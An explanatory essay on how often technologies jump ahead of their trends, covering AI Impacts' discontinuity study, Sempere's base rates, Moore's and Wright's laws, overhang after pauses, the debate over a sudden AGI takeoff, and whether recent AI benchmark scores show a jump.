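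The finding gives people who call AI unique a reason to search for comparable cases before concluding that there are none, but it is not evidence that AI resembles earlier technologies. The managers in these studies were running familiar kinds of projects, and their mistake, if it was one, was to overlook cases that existed. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

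### From railways to AI

Some questions about AI are close to the ones in these tests. A company planning a data centre can look up what earlier data centres cost, and a government department buying an AI system can check the record of past IT projects. The fact that a project uses AI is a weak reason to ignore the usual overruns.

The railways in Arup's class were all finished, and each had an outcome measured in money. A forecaster who uses electricity and the steam engine to predict AI's effect on employment, or the chance that it causes a catastrophe, has only a handful of cases and must decide what counts as the outcome and when to measure it. People also disagree about whether any class of past technologies can represent AI.

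A handful of cases also gives only a rough estimate of how often something happens, even if they are all good comparisons. If none of 46 randomly drawn cases ended in a certain kind of disaster, a true rate above about 6% would be hard to believe, since it would produce that result less than one time in twenty. With five cases, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 45%.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society also get less feedback than tournament forecasts. The tournament organisers could score forecasters on many questions within a few years and see whether the training helped. A forecast of what AI will do to society by 2050 gets a single score, which will come too late to help anyone choose a better method.

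## How often has technological progress jumped ahead of its trend?

Researchers can compare a new technology with its past trend, much as they compare a railway's cost with its budget. If record bridges have grown a few metres longer each decade, people expect the next record to be slightly longer again. The research group AI Impacts looked for inventions that arrived far ahead of such trends. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo led the work, which ran from 2015 to 2020. They wanted to know whether AI might jump ahead in the same way.

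AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a *discontinuity* as progress that arrived at least ten years earlier than the previous trend implied. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it was 10 to 100 years early and large if it was 100 or more. The investigation reports ten events that clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its trend.

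### How the team found its cases

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team collected about ninety suggestions. They offered a bounty on their website, posted questions on Facebook and Quora, and took ideas from people they knew. They also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and noted what the graphs were about. Some suggestions were inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others were trends, such as the height of buildings. As of December 2019, the team had not started or had not finished investigating about fifty suggestions.

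For each case, the team then chose what to measure. A better cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or injure fewer people. The team favoured measures that seemed likely to have jumped and had usable data, and often followed several for one invention. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They also avoided near copies of a measure they already knew had jumped.

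The team deliberately selected cases on the outcome. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen, so they looked where jumps seemed likely and followed no formal procedure for choosing cases.

### Converting a jump into years

To size a jump, the team divided the new progress by the past rate of progress and subtracted the years that had actually gone by:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

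Suppose a series rises from 400 to 600 over 100 years and then reaches 800 five years later. On a linear trend, the past rate is 2 units a year, so the last 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

An exponential trend grows by a constant percentage, so the calculation uses logarithms. Going from 400 to 600 in a century is growth of about 0.41% a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 takes 71 years:

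ln(800 ÷ 600) ÷ (ln(600 ÷ 400) ÷ 100) − 5 ≈ 71 − 5 = 66 years

The same three data points therefore give a discontinuity of 95 years if the trend is linear and 66 years if it is exponential. Both count as moderate. If the last value had been 820, the discontinuity would have been large under the linear trend (105 years) but still moderate under the exponential trend (72 years).

Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. That progress only returns it to its old trend.

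The researchers chose the shape of each trend by eye. They assumed progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. They also chose which period to use. When progress sped up, they generally waited for two fast steps in a row before treating the new pace as the trend, so the second fast step could count as a jump but later steps at the same pace would not.

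Some past trends are too short or too noisy to extrapolate, so a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was a clear break from a well-established trend. The team called the clear breaks *robust*. The Eiffel Tower, which isn't among the ten large, robust events, shows why they needed this test. By their formula, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but that record had barely changed since the pyramids. Measured against the tallest structures standing at the time, the tower was 54 years ahead.

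### Warships that may not have jumped at all

The Royal Navy's largest battleships show how much can depend on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the record for these ships from the seventeenth century to the 1870s. Measured against a linear trend followed by an exponential one, the record for tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) made eleven moderate jumps, and the record for displacement (the ship's weight) made six. The largest was *Warrior* in 1860, which was 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage.

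All 17 disappear if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up so sharply that it reaches infinity at a definite date. For tonnage, the team used this one, where c and d are constants fitted to the data:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

On this curve, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when ships would become infinitely large. Measured against the same kind of curve, the jump in the invented series above is about 19 years instead of 95 or 66.

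The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in 1869, which is a reason to distrust it. It also makes large jumps impossible near that date. *Warrior* appeared in 1860, so it could not have been more than nine years ahead of the curve, whatever its size. But this limit can't explain why the earlier jumps vanish against the hyperbola. The *Ville de Paris* was 31 years ahead of the usual trend in 1795, when the hyperbola still had 74 years to run. The team found no dramatically new technology in that ship, or in *Hibernia* and *Queen*, which also seemed to jump. Steady acceleration looks like a better explanation for those three. *Warrior* is a more plausible jump, because it was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, and iron probably allowed bigger ships.

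Using a hyperbolic trend instead of an exponential one matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship launched in 1858 that was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. The team had no long record for civilian ships, so they compared its tonnage with that of navy ships. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, the largest lead that the hyperbola allowed at that date. The ship was extraordinary by either trend, but the claim that it was four centuries early depends on choosing the exponential.

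### What the team found

The team examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities. These came from 63 events, since one event can cause discontinuities in several trends.

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

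The 14 large, robust discontinuities came from ten events. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
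| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

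The share of technologies with large, robust jumps depends on what you count. Going by Grace's descriptions, the 12 trends with such jumps fall in nine of the 21 areas, because the pyramid accounts for three trends in structure height and the *Great Eastern* for two in ship size. Counting areas instead of trends raises the share from 32% to 43%. Grace prefers to count events, since anyone can define more trends that are almost the same.

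Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend but contributed 14% of its total progress. Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. For example, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the new materials of the 1980s and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

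Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Using these rounded figures, the bomb was about 5,600 years ahead of an exponential trend and about three million years ahead of a linear one. Neither number is meant literally, but the jump is large on any reasonable trend. Grace points out that fission was a newly discovered source of energy and that a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than any earlier explosives research.

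The bomb is a much weaker example when measured by cost. The team found no clear sign that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than ordinary weapons, though its evidence was poor.

The 1858 telegraph cable jumped ahead of the trend on an equally specific measure, the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. The fastest ships took more than a week. The cable, which worked for only about a month, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable greatly sped up short messages, such as a merchant's prices, but not long reports.

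The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped with the first non-stop flight in 1919, because many years of improvement in aircraft could not affect the record until one could fly the whole distance. Ocean liners had held the record and improved it gradually for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, similar to the record average speed of a liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft then got faster every year, but none could cover the roughly 1,600 miles until John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

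The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start out very fast to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend. The first missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

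### Famous inventions that stayed close to trend

American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases treated with penicillin, never departed from their trend by more than ten years between 1916 and 2015, although penicillin had seemed likely to cause a jump. Deaths began their fastest fall slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Penicillin seems to have been little better at curing syphilis than an existing drug that people called a "magic bullet", but much less unpleasant to take. The team found no clear jump in the total burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused. They had no good numbers for that burden, so a jump in what mattered to patients remains possible.

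In 2012 the neural network AlexNet did so well in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs, that many people date the modern AI boom from it. The team found it only a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend covered just two years of results, so it is weak evidence that progress was smooth. In the much longer record for chess, the rating of the best program on a Swedish list had no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. The trend was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out.

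Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. The brightness of the most intense artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year before 1943, so a rise of about 5% was enough to put it ten years ahead. In a field where performance doubles every year, an invention would have to improve performance about a thousandfold to do the same, so even a result that transforms the field can be far too small to count.

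Other famous inventions gave mixed results. Whitney's cotton gin probably put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor and Grace did not consider the jump robust. Book prices fell sharply after the printing press appeared, but they had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The press did clearly speed up the growth of book production, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

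### Which measures jumped most

The team sorted its measures in two ways. First, *product* measures describe things people use, such as ships, while *technical* measures describe basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. Second, *performance* measures come close to the main point of the activity, while *features* are desirable but aren't the main point. For example, a ship's size is a product feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of product performance.

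| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.3 for product performance. One likely reason is that engineers can improve a single feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, could send a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. But its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and its owners ran it at a loss for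 years before selling it to a company that used it to lay cables.

Getting far ahead on performance is harder, because many people are already trying to improve it and a sacrifice elsewhere usually lowers it. This would explain why nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per unit weight but not clearly in power per dollar.

The data support this explanation only loosely. Only six trends measure product performance. One of them is cotton ginning, where two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. The team excluded them because the early records are unreliable, but including them would give performance two large jumps instead of none. At least half of the 73 product-feature jumps also come from just six trends, four for the height of structures and two for the size of warships. The 17 warship jumps are the ones that disappear when the trend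 is modeled as a hyperbola.

Grace adds that product features may be easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to spot jumps in them. The team also had three measures of overall value, such as the real price of books, and found no discontinuities. But overall value was especially hard to measure, and the team could easily have missed some.

### Why 32% is a loose upper bound

The team describes the figure of about a third as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends make a large, clear jump. They explicitly decline to apply it to technologies in general, because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain such a jump. Trends that nobody suggested, and that an image search for abrupt graphs would not have found, are probably less likely to have jumped.

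Short records tend to make the count too low. The team followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. For seven of the trends, data were usually so scarce that the team could do little more than check whether one particular invention was a jump, and the count includes no discontinuities from these seven. The method also requires at least two earlier data points to identify a jump, so it tends to miss jumps at the beginning of a technology.

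The share of trends with a jump depends partly on how long their records are. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If every trend had that same constant chance, about 5% of trends would show at least one over 50 years, and about 39% would over 500 years. Grace describes the 32% as at best an upper bound for "a chunk" of a trend's history. It is not an upper bound on the chance that a technology will ever jump.

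The team also found and corrected enough ordinary mistakes to expect that many small ones remain. Grace wouldn't be surprised if more work changed one or two of the ten events, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Nuño Sempere's checks

The forecaster Nuño Sempere investigated some of the same questions independently. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he found that no passenger ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899, and therefore called it a discontinuity of about 40 years. AI Impacts' figure is about 400 years because it measured how long the old rate of progress would have taken to produce such a ship, whereas Sempere measured how long other ships took to catch up. Ships grew faster in the late nineteenth century than they had before, so they caught up much sooner than the old rate implied.

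Sempere also studied the time needed to travel around the world and found four jumps. As with the warships, their size depended on the trend he used. On a linear trend, the switch from expeditions to liners and trains in 1870 was a jump of 740 years, and Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was a jump of one year. When he used the logarithm of travel time, so that each halving counted equally, the jumps were 1,986 and 27.5 years. He preferred a curve for these data because a straight line would eventually predict negative travel times.

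He warned that neither study could provide a base rate. Someone had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was surprising, and AI Impacts' cases have the same selection problem.

His next study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to fix this. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which he expected to be roughly random because its editors had not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a closer investigation would find a third of those large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and he rounds this to about 10%.

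This sample is less biased towards jumps than AI Impacts' collection, but its measurements are much rougher. Sempere didn't require numerical data, and he admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records a big jump in aviation on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in flight speed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

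Estimates differ partly because people count different things. The Wright brothers made powered flight possible, whereas the record for flight speed starts only once people can fly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes first achievements like the Wright brothers' because every measure that starts at zero must rise above it at some point, while jumps in existing trends seem to be rare. This rule is sensible for studying trends, but it leaves out the moment when an invention first becomes possible, which is what many people mean by a breakthrough.

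In the comments under Sempere's study, someone from AI Impacts compared it with theirs. Eight technologies appeared in both. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. Applying that fraction to Sempere's 12 big cases gives about five in 50, or 10%, which is close to his own estimate. Since Sempere counted whole technologies, the
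 fair comparison is with the 43% of areas in which AI Impacts found a large, robust jump. The gap between 10% and 43% suggests that searching for jumps inflates the rate several times over. But the 10% figure depends on one man's reading and a check against only seven cases, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The commenter also wondered whether broad categories, such as robotics, are more likely to contain a jump somewhere than narrow ones, such as condoms. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of each group. Medium jumps appeared in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones.

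### Can the right measure make anything look smooth?

One reader objected that, with enough archives and hindsight, a researcher can find some measure on which any development looks continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. Sempere replied that he had not done this. For example, he counted radar as a jump because it improved so quickly, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War. If he had explained some jumps away, the 24% figure would be too low, so his conclusion that jumps are fairly common would still hold.

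Another reader argued the opposite, that jumps are easier to find than people think, because an invention can be on trend by one measure and still jump ahead on another that matters just as much. This seems right, and a claim that a technology did or didn't jump means little unless the measure is specified. AI Impacts limits both problems by choosing measures that people would naturally care about, though its researchers still have to decide which those are.

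Readers also disagreed about jumps that come from a sudden rise in spending. One wanted to separate them from technological jumps, because a forecaster can ask whether anyone is likely to spend that much. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' cases had come from surges in investment. The two points are compatible, since the Manhattan Project's budget helps explain when the bomb arrived but doesn't change the size of the jump in explosive power.

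The first reader proposed asking instead whether a development was sudden for other large groups and for the decisions they had to make. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, for instance, had no part in the gradual growth of Western ships. This question is useful, but it is about surprise, which a technology's historical record can't settle alone. Grace thinks that someone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the 1957 jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and would soon have the range to cross an ocean. A government that watched only aircraft would not have had this warning.

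## Do technologies usually stay on trend, and has AI?

AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so its counts are a poor guide to how an ordinary technology behaves. Other researchers have collected performance records to forecast what products will cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, taking whatever data they could find rather than looking for jumps. They put the data online as the Performance Curve Database.

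### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two simple formulas describe most of these records fairly well. The first generalises Gordon Moore's famous prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. In this broader *Moore's law*, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−r × t)

Here t is time in years, r is the rate of improvement and B is the starting cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated r at about 0.10 for solar modules and 0.50 for transistors, so costs fell by roughly 10% and 39% a year.

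*Wright's law* comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane costs by Theodore Wright. It links cost to x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Under Moore's law a product gets cheaper over time whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law it gets cheaper only if people keep making it. Wright's law can also describe other kinds of performance, such as speed of production, which rises in proportion to x^w, where x is cumulative production (*Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, 2021).

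The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. Devendra Sahal worked out in 1979 that if total production grows exponentially at a rate g, x rises linearly with time and Moore's law becomes Wright's law with w = r ÷ g. Solar module production was doubling about every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote, so g was about 0.23. If costs fall 10% a year, w is about 0.43, and Wright's law predicts a 26% drop in cost with each doubling of production. Moore's law predicts the same drop over three years.

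Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data, so they couldn't distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Under Wright's law, a surge of investment could therefore steepen a trend without any new invention.

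### Forecasting with the later data hidden

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by *hindcasting*, which means fitting each formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was close behind. One formula that combined the two fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so bad that they dropped it from the comparison.

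Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that both laws usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. These tests also favored Wright's law somewhat, because the researchers used the true production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to guess.

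Errors grew with the *horizon*, the number of years ahead that a forecast looks. Farmer and Lafond modelled cost as a random walk with a downward drift: each year's cost is last year's cost, lowered by the trend and then knocked up or down by a shock that never wears off. For a horizon of h years and a trend estimated from n years of changes, their simplest model gives

expected squared error ∝ h + h² ÷ n

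The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further ahead you forecast. If the slope is estimated from five years of changes, the right-hand side is 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years and 100 at twenty, so the typical error (the square root) is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

They checked this against 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew at about the predicted pace, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple model implied, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for those runs, the model matched the errors well. For solar modules, it gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

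If technologies often departed far from their trends, a collection like this should contain more extreme errors than a bell curve would have. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such errors. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolating them useless.

### Which technologies could enter the collection?

Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost (or price) and production. That rule excludes products that failed quickly, and it probably excludes the earliest years of many others, before anyone kept records. The unit also had to keep the same function throughout, so a new kind of device would tend to start a new series. For example, ordinary explosives and nuclear weapons might well get separate curves, and neither curve would show the jump from one to the other.

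Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and dropped 13 whose costs weren't clearly falling. These included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but dropping the others selects on the outcome. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in 1965 couldn't have known that it would later be excluded. So the error ranges are best suited to technologies already known to be improving.

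The surviving technologies are also mostly chemicals and metals (39 of 53), and much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test after deleting half of the technologies at random and got similar results. The findings therefore don't depend on a small group of technologies, but this check can't correct a bias that most of them share.

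The collection supports the modest claim that once a product has been on sale for about a decade and is getting cheaper, its cost usually stays near its trend, with an error that grows over time. It provides much less evidence about the arrival of new capabilities, which is what people argue about with AI.

### Does a low base rate apply to advanced AI?

In work published in 2018 and updated in 2020, Grace's team at AI Impacts argued for starting with a low probability that progress would jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They reasoned that large jumps are very rare in technology, and they hadn't seen a convincing reason to treat AGI differently.

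AI Impacts examined the proposed reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI progress. One is that AI may help to design better AI, so that progress feeds on itself. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate the world. Another is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. It answered that few of the many simple things people have discovered caused jumps. A third is that the small evolutionary distance between humans and other apes may show that a slightly better brain can suddenly achieve far more. But evolution wasn't selecting for physics or engineering, and humans may owe much of their success to sharing ideas through language.

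*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* is the transcript of a 2021 discussion in which both sides tried to find out why they disagreed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, offered two generalisations: making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and bigger rewards attract more people. So in a large industry such as machine learning or semiconductors, someone has probably already found the ideas that take little work and have huge effects.

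Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden takeoff, agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but thought this wasn't enough to support Christiano's conclusion. He argued that sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, that core research teams often don't work well above about 50 people, and that a breakthrough doesn't always have predecessors that could do much of the same job.

Rob Bensinger made most of the detailed case against using base rates. He compared using a technology-wide base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Suppose an alien had told people in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day allow bombs that could destroy cities. They would need to study the physics to find out whether such a bomb might also ignite the atmosphere, and the history of ship and building sizes would be close to useless. Similarly, he argued,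 people can't learn how minds work from a hundred facts about early steam engines and telescopes.

Rohin Shah defended a starting figure of about 5%, based on an imagined count in which one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap. He would change it substantially if he learned that AGI involved something like new physics, but he saw no reason to think the human brain differed in kind from existing neural networks. He thought Yudkowsky did see such a difference, and that this explained much of the dispute.

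Sempere objected that 5% was too low because he had found big jumps in 24% of his 50 technologies. Shah replied that 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the chance for AI was much lower. Another reader gave one reason it would be lower, which is that the debate is about a jump at one particular moment. At the rate AI Impacts found, a trend has only about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one decade.

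That 1% is a sensible starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about how intelligence works. Bensinger is right that it can't rule out a specific mechanism, because counting past trends doesn't tell us what happens inside an AI system. But past trends are evidence about some of the premises. Richard Ngo pointed out that we can learn from history how rare great leaps of insight are, and how often people exaggerate the difference between a new technology and the old one.

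### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa also noticed in the same histories that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop was a modified bomber that barely made it. Its makers had sacrificed nearly everything else for range. Korzekwa thinks this is typical, because the easiest way to make something work at all is to ignore whatever would make it practical.

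He also found that fast progress often comes just before a breakthrough as well as after it. During the Manhattan Project, for example, engineers built explosive flash lamps far brighter than earlier lights, 15 to 20 years before the laser. If AI followed these patterns, people would have some warning, because they would see rapid improvement first and then a weak early version of whatever they feared.

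Nuclear weapons are the exception to the first pattern, because the first ones worked very well. Korzekwa attributes this to scarce material, secrecy and the need to produce a usable weapon quickly, which led the Manhattan Project's scientists to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. A company that trained a very expensive AI system in secret would have some of the same reasons to get it right the first time.

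Daniel Kokotajlo objected that most of these cases came from the discontinuity project. He said computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually, and AI might too. He added that AI might be more like large ships and buildings, which are mostly bigger versions of what already existed. Korzekwa thought the first objection was basically right, and that there may never be a clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. But he pointed out that his sample included penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia, and neither had turned out to be a discontinuity.

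He said he hadn't rigorously checked how far the patterns hold. The pattern of fast progress beforehand may not need a special explanation, since technology in general was speeding up for most of the period from 1700 to 2000.

### Do technologies catch up after a pause?

Some people who worry about AI also worry about pausing it. If a government banned AI development for five years while computer chips kept improving, developers might use the better chips to make five years of progress almost at once when the ban ended. The unused potential that builds up during the ban is called an *overhang*.

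For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* in late 2023, Jeffery Heninger looked for examples of overhang in the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database and the 21 case studies in the discontinuity project, several hundred graphs in all. An example had to show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then a rapid return to the trend because of better inputs.

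The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it, using a type of engine developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose quickly for two years, but it never quite reached its old trend and soon stalled again. Hardly anyone was spending serious money on it, and with more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner.

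Moving to the fourth generation of optical cables required three changes at once, so it took longer and brought a bigger gain. On a graph, this looked even more like an overhang, but the cause was internal to the technology.

Heninger suggested several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and researchers move to other fields and may not come back. And the input may improve more slowly once its makers lose a major customer, as chipmakers would if AI companies stopped buying.

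Heninger's study of several hundred graphs is decent evidence that overhangs are rare among technologies, but it is weak evidence about what follows a pause. Estimating how often technologies catch up would require counting the pauses with outside causes that later ended, which Heninger doesn't do. He discusses only a handful, too few to rule out even a high rate of catch-up.

Readers proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as another possible example of overhang. One commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* said the United States had seven full-size aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War and built 27 more during it. Heninger checked total tonnage and saw a possible overhang for the American navy, perhaps one for the Italian, and none for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, in places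 by a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that the United States was at war with Japan and would have built many ships anyway.

A reader of AI Impacts' blog gave a better reason to doubt the comparison. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

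### Has AI jumped?

AI now has its own performance records, so we can apply the ten-year test to them, though the test gets harder the faster a field moves. The first four rows below use Farmer and Lafond's estimates. The last two use the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

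| Measure | Past pace | Sudden gain needed to be ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of milk | Falls 2% a year | 1.2 times |
| Cost of solar modules | Falls 10% a year | 2.7 times |
| Cost of transistors | Falls 39% a year | 150 times |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | Falls 57% a year | 4,400 times |
| METR time horizon, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 7 months | 145,000 times |
| METR time horizon, recent estimates | Doubles every 4 months | 1.1 billion times |

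The last row follows from arithmetic. At one doubling every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or growth by a factor of about 1.07 billion. If the best model can manage a 16-hour task, a model ten years ahead of the trend would have to manage a task that takes a person more than eight million working years. No plausible event in AI could pass this test, so we can conclude very little from a failure to pass it.

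Claude Opus 4.6 was about a month ahead of trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026). *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months after GPT-5. That is 1.75 doublings, which would have taken seven months at the recent pace. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. If GPT-5's score fell by that much, the lead would be about two months.

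Top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score, have also risen fairly steadily lately. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch puts OpenAI's new model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. At Epoch's recent trend of 14 or 15 points a year, that 17-point gain would have taken about fourteen months. Other models had raised the record in between, so Astra itself raised it by less than 17 points.

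Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies that the earlier pace was about 8 points a year. This is a steeper slope, in which every model gains a little extra. People often confuse it with a jump, in which one model lands far ahead of the last, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets out to clarify the distinction. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI gains 0.9 years on its old trend each year, so it would be about two years ahead by September 2026 and would take eleven years to get ten years ahead, without any single model jumping.

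The steeper slope may matter just as much to someone who has to prepare for new capabilities, since it nearly halves the time available. It is also slightly puzzling, because nearly all of Grace's trends with a sharp change of pace also had a discontinuity. AI looks like an exception, but perhaps only because the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is so high.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the third record, rose so fast that it looks like the best candidate for a jump. The test measures whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, according to figures it revised in April. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

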